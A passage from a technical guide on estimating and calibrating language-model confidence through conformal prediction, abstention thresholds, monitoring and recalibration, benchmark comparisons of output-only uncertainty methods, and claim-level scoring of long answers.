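$$\sum_{i=0}^{w}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

With 9 errors in 180 answers, p is 8.6%. If the developer chose the 0.9 threshold before looking at these data, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate among answered questions is below 8.6%. That meets a 10% target but not a 5% one. To bring the bound below 5%, the developer needs about 59 accepted answers with no errors, 93 with one error or 124 with two.

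The bound is no longer valid if the developer uses the same data to choose the threshold. As an extreme case, suppose 10% of answers are wrong at every score. A developer sorts the graded answers by score and puts the threshold just above the highest-scoring error. The observed error rate above the threshold is then 0%, but 10% of new answers above it will be wrong. Trying a few thresholds and keeping the best one causes the same problem, but milder.

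The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of graded answers and calculate the bound on another. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes a way to use one set for both. The developer lists the candidate thresholds in advance and divides the allowed 5% chance of a false assurance equally among them. With five thresholds, each bound needs 99% confidence. From the thresholds whose bounds are within the target, the developer then picks the one that lets the model answer the most questions.

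Suppose the other two thresholds are 0.7 and 0.6, and that their observed error rates are already above 10%. The 0.9 threshold now narrowly misses the 10% target, at 10.2%. The developer has to either grade more answers or require unanimous samples, which means answering 40% of questions instead of 60%.

Sometimes no threshold passes. Dong and Shinnou treat this as a valid result, which means the available model, score and labels can't support the target. They tested seven open models on 100 random splits of the data, using semantic entropy from ten samples. On TriviaQA with a 5% error target, a threshold passed in every split for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 72% of questions on average with an error rate of 4.2%. For Vicuna-7B, a threshold passed in only one split.

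However, their experiments don't follow the corrected procedure. They test every observed score as a threshold at the uncorrected confidence level, and justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. The published algorithm doesn't stop at the first failure, so their proof doesn't cover it. On CommonsenseQA, it found a threshold for Vicuna-13B at the 5% target in 14 splits, and the error rate in those splits averaged 5.5%. A developer should use the corrected version or separate data.

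### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold so that an error rate is bounded when new cases resemble the old ones. In its standard form it returns a set of possible answers instead of abstaining. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, describe the split version, which keeps a calibration set apart from any data used to design the score:

1. Choose a nonconformity score, which is higher when an answer fits the model's output less well. One minus self-consistency is a simple choice.
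2. Calculate the score of the correct answer to each of the n calibration questions.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the cutoff, where α is the target error rate and

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

4. For a new question, return every candidate answer whose score is at or below the cutoff.

With 500 calibration examples and a 10% error target, 501 × 0.9 is 450.9, which rounds up to 451, so the cutoff is the 451st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.75. In the patent example, 1998 scores 0.4, 1997 scores 0.7 and 1999 scores 0.9, so the application returns 1998 and 1997, whose scores are below the cutoff.

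The proof requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. If there are no ties, the score of the new question's correct answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501. The chance that its rank is 451 or less is 451/501, or just over 90%. This argument holds even for a poor score, but the sets will be larger.

The guarantee for sets doesn't carry over to single answers. Suppose an application responds only when the set contains exactly one answer, which happens for half the questions. If the sets miss the correct answer 10% of the time and all the misses fall in that half, 20% of the responses will be wrong. The bound for selective answering better suits an application that gives one answer or none.

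### Building the sets from sampled answers

Many conformal methods for language models use token probabilities, but Su and colleagues designed LofreeCP for APIs that don't provide them. Estimating a probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, could take 9,604 samples, but conformal prediction needs only a useful ranking, so a few dozen samples can be enough.

Frequency alone is too coarse, because with ten samples it can take only ten values above zero and many answers tie. LofreeCP therefore adds two terms:

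$$N(y) = -F(y) + \lambda_1 H - \lambda_2 S(y).$$

F is the self-consistency of answer y. H is the entropy of all the samples divided by the logarithm of their number. S is the similarity between y and the most frequent answer, and this term is omitted when y is the most frequent answer. Suppose an answer appears in six of ten samples. H is 0.29 if the other four agree with one another and 0.53 if they all differ, so the answer counts as less certain in the second case. The developer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂ using separate validation questions.

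The table shows the average number of answers per set for Llama 2 13B. Smaller sets are more useful, provided they reach the target.

| Dataset and target error rate | LofreeCP | Conformal prediction with token probabilities | Fixed number of most frequent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 20% | 2.19 | 2.25 | 2.70 |
| TriviaQA, 25% | 1.43 | 1.59 | 1.90 |
| WebQuestions, 35% | 5.33 | 4.61 | 6.20 |
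| WebQuestions, 45% | 1.60 | 2.02 | 2.91 |

LofreeCP roughly matched or beat the method that uses token probabilities, except at the strictest target on WebQuestions. On multiple-choice questions, its sets were the smallest or tied for smallest in 12 of 16 subjects. This is good evidence that sets need not be much larger when token probabilities are unavailable. But the targets were lenient, the models were small, and calibration used 5,000 labeled questions for TriviaQA, plus another 2,500 to choose the weights.

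### When the right answer is never sampled

LofreeCP gives the correct answer an infinite score if it is missing from the model's samples. With 500 calibration questions and a 10% target error rate, the threshold is the 451st smallest score, which is finite only if the correct answer is missing for at most 49 questions. If it is missing for 50 or more, the threshold is infinite and the application would have to return every possible answer, which it can't do because it can only return answers the model produced.

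Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, turn this limit into a test that a developer can run before calibrating. Their minimum risk level is

$$\alpha_{\min} = \frac{\text{calibration questions with no correct sample}}{n+1}.$$

If 75 of 500 questions have no correct sample, the minimum is 75/501, or 15.0%. The calibration rule also counts the new question as a possible failure, so the lowest target it can meet is 76/501, or 15.2%.

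In tests of five open models on six datasets, with 20 samples per question, coverage usually fell short when the target error rate was below the minimum and was sufficient when it was above. Taking more samples lowered the minimum, but each additional sample helped less than the one before. If the minimum is too high, the developer can sample more, switch to a better model, give the model reference documents, or accept a higher error rate.

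### Removing claims or rejecting whole answers

A long list of alternative texts would be of little use for an answer with several claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead make one answer less specific until it is likely to be fully correct. For example, an application could remove a doubtful expiry date from a patent description and keep the rest.

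The method splits each calibration answer into claims, scores each claim and has people grade them. For each answer, it then finds the lowest threshold for which it and every stricter one leave only true claims. It sets the conformal cutoff from these thresholds by the same rule as before. The application removes all claims that score below the cutoff. This guarantees that, on average, at least a chosen share of filtered answers contain no false claims.

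Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, with 50 graded answers for each of three tasks. They scored each claim by how many of five other sampled answers contained it. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers from roughly 25% to 80%. The share rose by about 15 percentage points for search questions, where a quarter of the claims were removed, and by about the same amount for mathematics, where a tenth were removed.

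A filtered answer counts as correct even if the filter removes every claim, so developers should also report how many answers end up empty. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict targets often produced empty or uninformative answers, even when the model had reference documents. In their tests, small NLI models scored claims at least as well as much larger language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

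Removing claims works poorly for mathematics, where a proof with a missing step may be useless. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, keep or reject whole answers instead:

1. Sample 20 answers to each question.
2. Have another model score each claim, assuming that the earlier claims are true, and multiply the scores. Three claims at 0.9 give the answer a score of 0.73.
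3. Use graded calibration answers to set a cutoff.
4. For a new question, pick at random among the answers that reach the cutoff, with some chance of abstaining.

The chance of abstaining rises as fewer answers pass. If s is the share of samples that reach the cutoff, it is

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{\beta}{\beta + (1-\beta)s},$$

where β is 0.1 in the experiments. The application abstains 10% of the time if every sample passes, 18% if half pass, 53% if two of 20 pass, and always if none do.

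In tests on Llama 3.3 70B, both the new method and claim removal met their targets for factual accuracy. On mathematics, claim removal left many answers incomplete at targets of 60% or higher, while the new method's answers were more likely to be complete as the target became stricter. On biographies, the result depended on how bad a refusal is considered to be. The judge model rated a heavily edited biography above none at all, so claim removal scored better overall. The new method is therefore most promising for tasks where a partial answer has little value.

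### What the guarantee covers

A conformal guarantee holds on average over new cases like those in the calibration set. Suppose 80% of questions are about American patents, where the application's error rate is 5%, and 20% are about European patents, where it is 30%. The average error rate is 10%, so the application meets a 10% target, but users asking about European patents face three times that rate.

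The average also covers repeated draws of the calibration set. With 500 examples, a 90% target and no ties, one calibration set will usually produce coverage between 87% and 93%. Coverage varies much more with small sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly calibrated on 25 answers and tested on another 25, the measured share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. By contrast, the Clopper–Pearson bound holds with a stated confidence for the data the developer collected.

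The guarantee holds only on average across questions, and *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact guarantees for every kind of input are generally impossible with finite data. A developer who knows which groups of questions matter can set a separate cutoff for each, but every group then needs its own labelled examples. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) instead learns a correction to the score from the content of each prompt. It reports more even coverage across prompts, but its formal guarantee is still an average.

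Even the average error rate does not hold when the mix of questions changes. If European patents grow from 20% to 50% of the questions in the example, the overall error rate rises from 10% to 17.5%, although the model and threshold stay the same.

Chen and colleagues also tested calibrating on claims from GPT-4 when the application used another model. Factual accuracy often fell below the target, especially on mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought accuracy back to the target, but many more answers came out empty. Calibrating on difficult cases can therefore protect against them, but only if the developer anticipates roughly how common they will be.

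### When the provider changes the model

The model behind an API name can also change while the application's code stays the same. OpenAI offers the name "chat-latest" for a recent model used in ChatGPT and regularly changes which model it points to. The company's changelog has entries for this name on May 5, May 28, June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. A developer who graded answers throughout May could have mixed two models in one calibration set.

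OpenAI recommends other models for production use, most recently the GPT-6.2 family. An application that used "chat-latest" anyway would have needed new calibration data after each of the five later entries. Grading 300 answers each time, at the earlier price of $2 per label, would have cost $3,000 in total.

A fixed model name is safer, but the behaviour behind it can still change. On September 25, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, without changing their names. It advised developers whose applications use images to rerun their evaluations. A threshold set on images before that date might have been too strict or too lenient afterwards.

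### Monitoring and recalibration

Some changes are visible without any grading, but a model can also become less accurate while its confidence scores stay the same. A monitoring routine therefore needs both automatic checks and fresh labels:

1. Save the model name, prompt version, sampling settings, score and threshold with every answer. Use a fixed model version if the provider offers one.
2. Every week, and after any relevant entry in the provider's changelog, send the same 100 questions to the model and compare the scores with earlier runs. A clear change suggests that the model or its settings have changed.
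3. Track the share of users' questions that the application answers. If this share moves while the scores on the fixed questions stay the same, the users' questions have probably changed. With 200 questions a week and a usual share of 60%, differences of up to about 7 percentage points are normal.
4. Every month, grade a random sample of 100 answers that the application gave, and a smaller sample of those it withheld. The withheld answers show whether the threshold has become too strict.
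5. Set an alarm in advance, such as ten or more wrong answers out of the 100.
6. After an alarm or a change of model, send answers to a reviewer or use a stricter threshold until new labels are ready. Then fit the probabilities and choose the threshold again, without mixing in grades from the old model.

The alarm in step 5 detects large changes much better than small ones:

| True error rate among given answers | Chance of an alarm in one month |
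|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 15% | 94% |

Even if the error rate stays at 5%, there is a 29% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. After an alarm with no known cause, the developer can grade another 100 answers before recalibrating. If an error rate of 10% would be harmful, 100 labels a month are too few, because the alarm would fail to go off almost half the time at that rate.

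## Testing an estimate and comparing the methods

Before launching an application, a developer needs to know whether a confidence score works on their own questions and whether a cheaper one would work as well.

### A test protocol

1. Collect answers as for calibration, from a random sample of users' questions and with the application's own settings. Record the kind of each question, such as American or European patents.
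2. Grade each answer. Code can grade numbers, options and programs. Ou and colleagues, for example, use HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that come with unit tests. A language model can grade free text against a reference answer, but a person should grade about 100 of the same answers to measure the model's error rate as a grader.
3. Split the graded answers in two. Use one part to choose prompts, weights and thresholds, and the other only for the final test. Keep questions about the same fact or document in the same part.
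4. Give every method the same number of calls. A method that takes six calls should compete with the self-consistency of six samples, not with a confidence stated in one call.
5. Add baselines that cost nothing: the length of the answer, the average accuracy for that kind of question, and the same confidence for every answer.
6. Report discrimination and calibration separately, with confidence intervals.

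At the prices given earlier, making six calls for each of 500 questions costs about $51. Expert grading of one answer per question, at $2 per answer, costs $1,000. Methods that score the same answer can use the same grade, so testing another method adds little to the total cost.

GPT-5-mini's results on CoQA, a set of questions about passages, show why the last step matters. The model got 95.6% of the answers right when it stated a single number. The first row of the table is calculated from that accuracy, and the other rows come from the benchmark described below.

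| Confidence score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95.6% for every answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0.042 |
| Number stated in one call | 0.68 | 0.010 | 0.041 |
| SteerConf | 0.78 | 0.440 | 0.237 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking answers. The stated number also looks excellent by ECE, but its Brier score is barely better than the constant's. SteerConf, which combines answers from cautious and confident prompts, ranked the answers best but had by far the worst calibration. Platt scaling could improve that calibration.

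### How many errors a test needs

AUROC compares the scores of right answers with those of wrong ones, so its precision depends mainly on the size of the smaller group. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for 500 questions and a true AUROC of 0.80, assuming that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers | Margin for AUROC |
|---|---|---|
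| 70% | 150 | ±0.04 |
| 90% | 50 | ±0.06 |
| 95% | 25 | ±0.09 |
| 98% | 10 | ±0.14 |

GPT-5-mini made only about 20 errors on CoQA, so the gap between 0.68 and 0.78 could be due to chance.

A paired bootstrap is a good way to compare two methods. The developer draws 500 questions from the test set at random, allowing repeats, calculates both AUROCs on that draw and records the difference. After 2,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval. Each draw uses the same questions for both methods, so much of the chance variation cancels out. If the interval includes zero, the cheaper method is the sensible choice.

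### The June 2026 benchmark

Wang and Zhang follow much of this protocol in their comparison of 24 output-only methods, although their published averages have no confidence intervals. They tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on four question sets. TriviaQA, CoQA and HotpotQA were open-ended, and HotpotQA's questions require several facts. The fourth set was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

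Each set provided 500 test questions and another 50 for tuning. Sampling methods drew five answers at a temperature of 1, and the model reasoned before it answered. GPT-5.1 graded the open-ended answers against reference answers.

The table gives averages over the 12 combinations of model and open-ended set. The call counts follow from the published setup, except for SteerConf's, which assumes five prompts.

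| Method | Calls per question | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging phrase | 1 | 0.698 | 0.254 |
| Single number | 1 | 0.722 | 0.235 |
| Two candidates | 1 | 0.746 | 0.210 |
| Verbalized probability distribution | 1 | 0.771 | 0.141 |
| Hedging phrase, averaged over samples | 5 | 0.790 | 0.146 |
| Single number, averaged | 5 | 0.808 | 0.121 |
| Two candidates, averaged | 5 | 0.820 | 0.119 |
| Verbalized probability distribution, averaged | 5 | 0.825 | 0.086 |
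| Eleven sampling methods | 6 | 0.756 to 0.783 | 0.120 to 0.208 |
| BSDetector | 7 | 0.776 | 0.173 |
| DiNCo | 6 | 0.817 | 0.127 |
| SteerConf | 5 | 0.826 | 0.162 |

Changing the requested format is the improvement that takes the least extra computation. Asking the model for a distribution instead of a single number raised AUROC by 0.049 and required a longer output but no extra call. One call in this format did about as well as sampling methods that used six.

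Averaging raised AUROC by a further 0.054 for the distribution and by 0.086 for the single number, at about five times the cost.

The gain probably comes from combining stated confidence with agreement between samples. Each sample contains an answer and a stated confidence, and software averages the confidence for each group of matching answers. Samples that give a different answer lower the average, so the score also reflects agreement. Ordinary sampling methods require almost the same calls but use only the agreement. A developer who already samples five answers should therefore ask for a distribution in each one.

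SteerConf and DiNCo also combine agreement with stated confidence. SteerConf's lead of 0.001 over the averaged distribution is too small to matter, and its ECE was almost twice as high. ECE is less reliable for the sampling methods because most of their scores are not probabilities and had to be rescaled first, so AUROC is the fairer comparison for them.

Within the sampling group, methods that compare answers by entailment did best. SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.783, the degree measure 0.782 and kernel language entropy 0.781. Average embedding similarity had 0.765 and semantic entropy 0.761. The benchmark did not include plain self-consistency, so developers can't use it to see how much these measures add to a simple count of matching answers.

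More elaborate methods were mostly disappointing:

- COTA, which checks whether sampled chains of reasoning contain the same steps, had an AUROC of 0.698. Wang and Zhang suggest that it is too strict, because two valid chains can reach the same answer by different steps.
- PathWeight merges the chains into a graph and scores each answer by the paths that lead to it. It reached 0.760.
- ArgLLMs generates arguments for and against an answer and combines their stated strengths. It reached 0.721.
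- Collab has five specialist copies of the model propose answers and five general ones reassess them. It reached 0.787, but takes at least ten calls, and a correct minority answer can give way to the majority.

### Differences between models and question sets

An average over four models can differ greatly from the result for any one of them. The next table gives AUROC for the smallest model and for GPT-5-mini, averaged over the three open-ended sets.

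| Method | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized probability distribution, one call | 0.765 | 0.817 |
| Verbalized probability distribution, averaged | 0.826 | 0.809 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.801 | 0.750 |
| SteerConf | 0.848 | 0.795 |

Agreement between samples was more informative than one stated distribution for Qwen3-4B, but less informative for GPT-5-mini. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini's wording varies more, which makes matching answers harder to recognize.

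Averaging raised GPT-5-mini's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 on two of the three datasets. Its distributions seem slightly worse overall only because of a decline on CoQA, where the model made about 28 errors. The gains were smaller than for Qwen3-4B, so a developer with a strong model should check whether five calls are worth the money.

Averaging can also worsen calibration when a model is nearly always right. On CoQA, it raised the ECE of GPT-5-mini's single stated number from 0.010 to 0.108, because a few samples that disagreed lowered a confidence that had been about right. On HotpotQA, where the models were much less accurate, averaging helped. It cut the ECE of Qwen3-4B, which got about a quarter of the questions right, from 0.643 to 0.319. A single call for a distribution gave an even lower ECE of 0.198.

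In a test on Qwen3-4B, AUROC generally rose with the number of samples for sampling methods, but for averaged stated confidence it fluctuated without a steady gain. This is limited evidence from one small model, but it suggests starting with five samples and adding more only if a test shows a benefit.

### Multiple-choice questions

When the possible answers are known in advance, a method can examine each one. T3, short for "think twice before trusting", asks the model to argue for every option and then assign probabilities based on all the arguments. UF Calibration multiplies a measure of how concentrated the sampled answers are by a measure of how firmly the model keeps to an option when the prompt replaces that option's text with "all other options are wrong".

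These two methods ranked answers best on TruthfulQA. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Method | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| T3 | 0.858 | 0.134 |
| UF Calibration | 0.856 | 0.120 |
| Two candidates, averaged | 0.848 | 0.106 |
| Verbalized probability distribution, averaged | 0.844 | 0.060 |
| Two candidates, one call | 0.800 | 0.156 |
| Verbalized probability distribution, one call | 0.795 | 0.089 |
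| SteerConf | 0.765 | 0.099 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.692 | 0.166 |

The averaged distribution is the better default, because its AUROC is only 0.014 lower and it is much better calibrated. T3 can also reduce accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 66% of answers right with T3, compared with 78% when it answered directly, possibly because arguments for wrong options influenced its choices. Semantic entropy did poorly, perhaps because TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, which a model can repeat in every sample, but one question set is not enough to confirm this explanation.

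### Two earlier comparisons

Two studies from 2025 tested older models and reached partly different conclusions.

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, tested chat versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, along with GPT-4o mini, as black boxes. They published the results in March 2025. Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio,

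$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}},$$

where each A is an area under the accuracy-rejection curve, with answer quality in place of accuracy. Random rejection has a PRR of 0 and perfect rejection a PRR of 1. The measure doesn't require a cutoff between right and wrong, so it also works for translations and summaries.

Sampling methods clearly outperformed stated confidence on CoQA and TriviaQA, but stated confidence did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Three graph measures based on entailment performed best on average across all the question-answering sets.

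A second part of the study used base versions of the two open models and grouped the results by answer length. For answers of one or two characters, the probability of the answer's tokens had a PRR of 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the degree measure. For answers of 211 to 1,000 characters, token probability had a PRR of 0.26 and the degree measure 0.63. An API user without log probabilities can therefore use the degree measure and get slightly worse results only on very short answers.

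Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks (two numerical, two multiple-choice and two free-text) and compared each answer with 15 further samples. Entailment-based scores were usually the best black-box scores, but the ranking of the others varied between benchmarks. On one set of open questions, Gemini was right 28% of the time overall and 63% when confidence was at least 0.6. An accuracy figure like this should be reported with the share of questions answered, because a strict threshold can raise accuracy by rejecting almost every answer.

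They also asked models to judge whether each answer was correct. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.51 on Gemini's answers, compared with 0.88 for a score based on semantic entropy. This is weak evidence against using current models as judges, because the models tested were older and the prompt allowed only "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", which left them no room to redo the calculation.

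In all three studies, entailment worked better than simpler ways of comparing sampled free text. The results differ most on stated confidence, which was weak on open questions in the LM-Polygraph tests but competitive in Wang and Zhang's June 2026 study. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, but Wang and Zhang also used better formats and let the models reason first. None of the studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so their rankings are more useful for choosing which methods to test than as a substitute for testing.

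In the second study, a weighted average of several scores ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six benchmarks for Gemini. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python package that computes the individual scores and learns the weights from questions with known answers. Its sampling and judging methods work with any chat model the package supports, but its other methods need log probabilities.

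### Labels that favor the wrong method

A test of an uncertainty estimate is only as reliable as the labels that mark each answer right or wrong. Many studies have graded free text by its overlap with a reference answer, often using ROUGE-L, which counts words shared in the same order. Its F1 version combines the share of the answer's words that match with the share of the reference's words that do. If the reference is "1998", the answer "1998" scores 1, but "The patent expired in 1998" scores 0.33 because only one of its five words matches. A grader using the common threshold of 0.5 would mark the second answer wrong because of its extra words, even though it is correct.

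Suppose a model gives 50 one-word answers and 50 sentences, and 80% of each group are right. The grader grades the one-word answers correctly but marks all 50 sentences as wrong. The table shows the AUROC of two scores under correct labels and under this grader's labels.

| Confidence score | Correct labels | Word-overlap labels |
|---|---|---|
| Higher for shorter answers | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| A useful score unrelated to length | 0.80 | 0.60 |

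The useless score, which is based on length, now looks excellent, and the useful score looks poor. Random grading errors would also have moved the useful score towards 0.5, but they would not have made the length-based score look better.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove this distinction in general and show that the problem affects real comparisons. They tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of grading answers, on four models and four question sets. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the methods. Answer length alone was competitive with real methods when the grader compared words or embeddings, but came last when a language model judged the answers. The language-model judges agreed best with human grades on a sample of 450 answers.

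Many of the affected methods add up or multiply token probabilities, so this bias is less of a concern for users of output-only methods. But it can inflate the measured performance of any score that changes with length. A developer who finds that answer length has a high AUROC in their own test should read the short and long answers that the grader marked wrong before trusting any ranking.

### Errors by automatic judges

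Language-model judges are better graders, but they still make mistakes. Vashurin and colleagues used GPT-4 to check claims in generated biographies and compared a sample of its verdicts with human labels. The two agreed on 98% of the English claims and 89% of the Arabic, Russian and Chinese ones. A judge that works in one language or subject therefore needs to be checked again in another.

Even a small error rate in the judge can distort the measured AUROC when the model being tested is accurate. Suppose a judge catches every wrong answer but also rejects 2% of the right ones at random, and the uncertainty score's true AUROC is 0.85. If the model gives 500 answers with 70% accuracy, the judge adds 7 false errors to the 150 real ones, and the measured AUROC is 0.83. At 95% accuracy, the judge adds 9 or 10 false errors to only 25 real ones, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.75. The remedy that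 takes the least work is for a person to recheck every answer the judge marked wrong, plus a random sample of those it marked right.

The judge should also be a different model from any that helps produce the confidence score. Santilli and colleagues warn that shared errors could otherwise inflate the score's apparent performance. Developers who tune the weights in the UQLM package should therefore supply their own grading function. Without one, the original model compares its own answers with the answer key, and it can also serve as one of the scorers.

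### Familiar questions are too easy

In the June benchmark, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 87% to 89% of the TriviaQA questions and 93% to 96% of the CoQA questions, depending on how it stated its confidence. Stronger models probably leave even fewer errors to detect. Some answers may have been marked wrong because of mistakes in the reference answers. Both sets have been public for years, so a model may have seen the questions in training.

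The best way to get enough errors is to grade more of the application's own questions. A model with 95% accuracy makes about 50 errors in 1,000 questions, which gives a margin of about ±0.06. Very hard benchmarks are a poor substitute because sampling scores can fall close to chance on them, as in the Pinocchio study.

### Choosing a method

The table lists reasonable starting points, none of which needs log probabilities or a custom temperature. The label counts exclude the test set and the roughly 100 graded answers that Platt scaling needs.

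| Situation | Method to try first | Calls per question | Labels to build it | Answer type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one call is affordable | Verbalized probability distribution | 1 | None | Short facts, options |
| One call, and the answer is a calculation | Reasoning, then one stated number | 1 | None | Numbers |
| About five calls are affordable | Verbalized probability distribution, averaged | 5 | None | Short facts, options |
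| Stated confidence hardly varies | Self-consistency, or the degree measure for free text | 5 to 10 | None | Numbers, options, short text |
| The options are known and ranking matters most | T3 | One per option, plus one | None | Options |
| Many questions are ambiguous | Input clarification | About 31 | None | Short facts |
| The model may repeat the same wrong answer | Second model from another developer | 2 | A few hundred, to measure shared errors | Short facts, options |
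| Several calls and some labels are available | Logistic regression on sampling scores | About 25 | 250 to 1,000 | Short text |
| Many questions, little money for grading | Existing error predictor, such as Pinocchio | 1 | None | Questions like those it was trained on |
| Many questions and a grading budget | New error predictor | 1 | 5,000 or more | Whatever the labels cover |

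## Long answers and agents

Most of the methods compared so far score one short answer. If 24 of a report's 25 claims are true and the other is a wrong drug dose, a score of 0.96 for the whole report would be accurate, but the reader couldn't use it to tell which claim to check or how much harm the error could do. Scoring agents, which are language models that take a series of actions with tools, has a similar problem, because one bad step can ruin an otherwise sensible run.

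Measures designed for short answers also work poorly on long ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *LUQ* that long answers to the same question look similar even when their details differ. For biographies written by GPT-4, the degree measure had a correlation of only −0.04 with the share of true claims, whereas a useful uncertainty score would have a strongly negative one.

### Scoring each claim

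Claim-level methods look for weak points within the text:

1. Generate the text, then sample several more texts from the same prompt.
2. Have a language model split the original text into short claims that can each be true or false.
3. Use an NLI model to estimate the probability that each sampled text entails each claim.
4. Average these probabilities over the samples, and flag or remove the claims with low scores.

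Suppose a model writes this about the inventor in the patent example: "Karin Holm was a Swedish engineer who patented a valve in 1978. She was born in 1921 and studied in Uppsala." The table compares these four claims with ten sampled biographies, assuming the NLI model makes no mistakes.

| Claim | Samples that support it | Samples that contradict it | Samples that don't mention it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
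| Holm was a Swedish engineer | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Holm patented a valve in 1978 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Holm was born in 1921 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Holm studied in Uppsala | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.3 |

The average score of 0.65 hides the difference between the two well-supported claims and the two weak ones. With a threshold of 0.5, the application would flag the birth year and the university. The samples give different birth years, but most leave out the university, which could be invented or a true detail that few biographies include. Asking the model several times where Holm studied would help distinguish these cases.

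LUQ, the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, scores sentences instead of claims and, like SelfCheckGPT, ignores the neutral category:

$$P = \frac{e^{\ell_e}}{e^{\ell_e} + e^{\ell_c}},$$

where ℓ_e and ℓ_c are the NLI model's raw scores for entailment and contradiction. If a sample doesn't mention Uppsala, the NLI model might give 1% to entailment, 3% to contradiction and 96% to neutral. LUQ would turn this into a support of 0.25, based on the 4% that is left. It then averages over sentences and samples to get a confidence for each text, and over all the texts to get one uncertainty score for the question.

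On 500 biographies, LUQ's uncertainty correlated with the share of true claims at −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro and −0.60 for GPT-4. SelfCheckGPT came close, at −0.84 and −0.53. GPT-4 declined to answer about a quarter of the questions about rarely mentioned people, which left fewer bad biographies to detect. Rejecting the most uncertain 15% of questions raised the share of true claims from 68% to 75% for GPT-3.5. Two variants of LUQ, which split the text into claims or compare individual sentences, did better than the original.

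*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared many such methods on newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The simple average of entailment probabilities was the best method or within 0.01 of the best in all ten combinations of model and dataset. The best AUROC for detecting false claims ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. For whole sentences it never exceeded 0.72, so splitting sentences into claims is worth the effort. Few of the scores were well calibrated, so most would need recalibration before they could be used as probabilities.

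Removing the lowest-scoring half of the claims raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on biographies from 72% to about 90%. But for every 100 original claims, this removed about 27 true ones along with about 23 false ones. It is therefore usually better to flag low-scoring claims for checking than to delete them, unless a false claim does much more harm than a missing one. The conformal filter described earlier can set the threshold with a guarantee, but it also removes true claims.

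As an overall score, the average of the claim scores predicted the share of true claims better than the minimum did, which is unsurprising because that share is itself an average. The lowest-scoring claims are still worth checking when a single error could be damaging.

The biographies had about 25 claims each, so comparing every claim with ten samples takes about 250 comparisons. Using more than five samples brought negligible gains. At the earlier price of $0.017 per text, the original and five samples cost about $0.10 in total.

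### Errors in the splitting

A claim-level score is only as good as the split, which can go wrong in several ways:

- **Claims that are too large.** "Holm was a Swedish engineer who patented a valve in 1978" contains two claims. A sample that gives 1979 fails to entail the whole sentence, so the true part gets a low score too. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) reports that a first split often leaves several claims together, and adds a second split to separate them.
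- **Claims that are too small.** Some methods turn each claim into a question and measure whether the model answers it consistently. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, including comedian and writer, so varied answers don't indicate an error. These methods had an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.65 on claims.
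- **Lost context.** "She was born in 1921" is useless without the name, and "the drug is safe" may have lost the words "for adults".
- **Missing claims.** If the splitter leaves out a claim, nothing checks it.

A developer should compare a few dozen splits with the original texts before trusting the scores. Matching claims across samples that paraphrase or reorder them is also an open problem, according to *DECK* (2026).

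Claims in the same text also affect one another. A model that has called Holm Norwegian may then invent a Norwegian university. *IUQ* (2026) allows for this by adjusting each claim's score when earlier claims in the text conflict with the model's output elsewhere.

### Code

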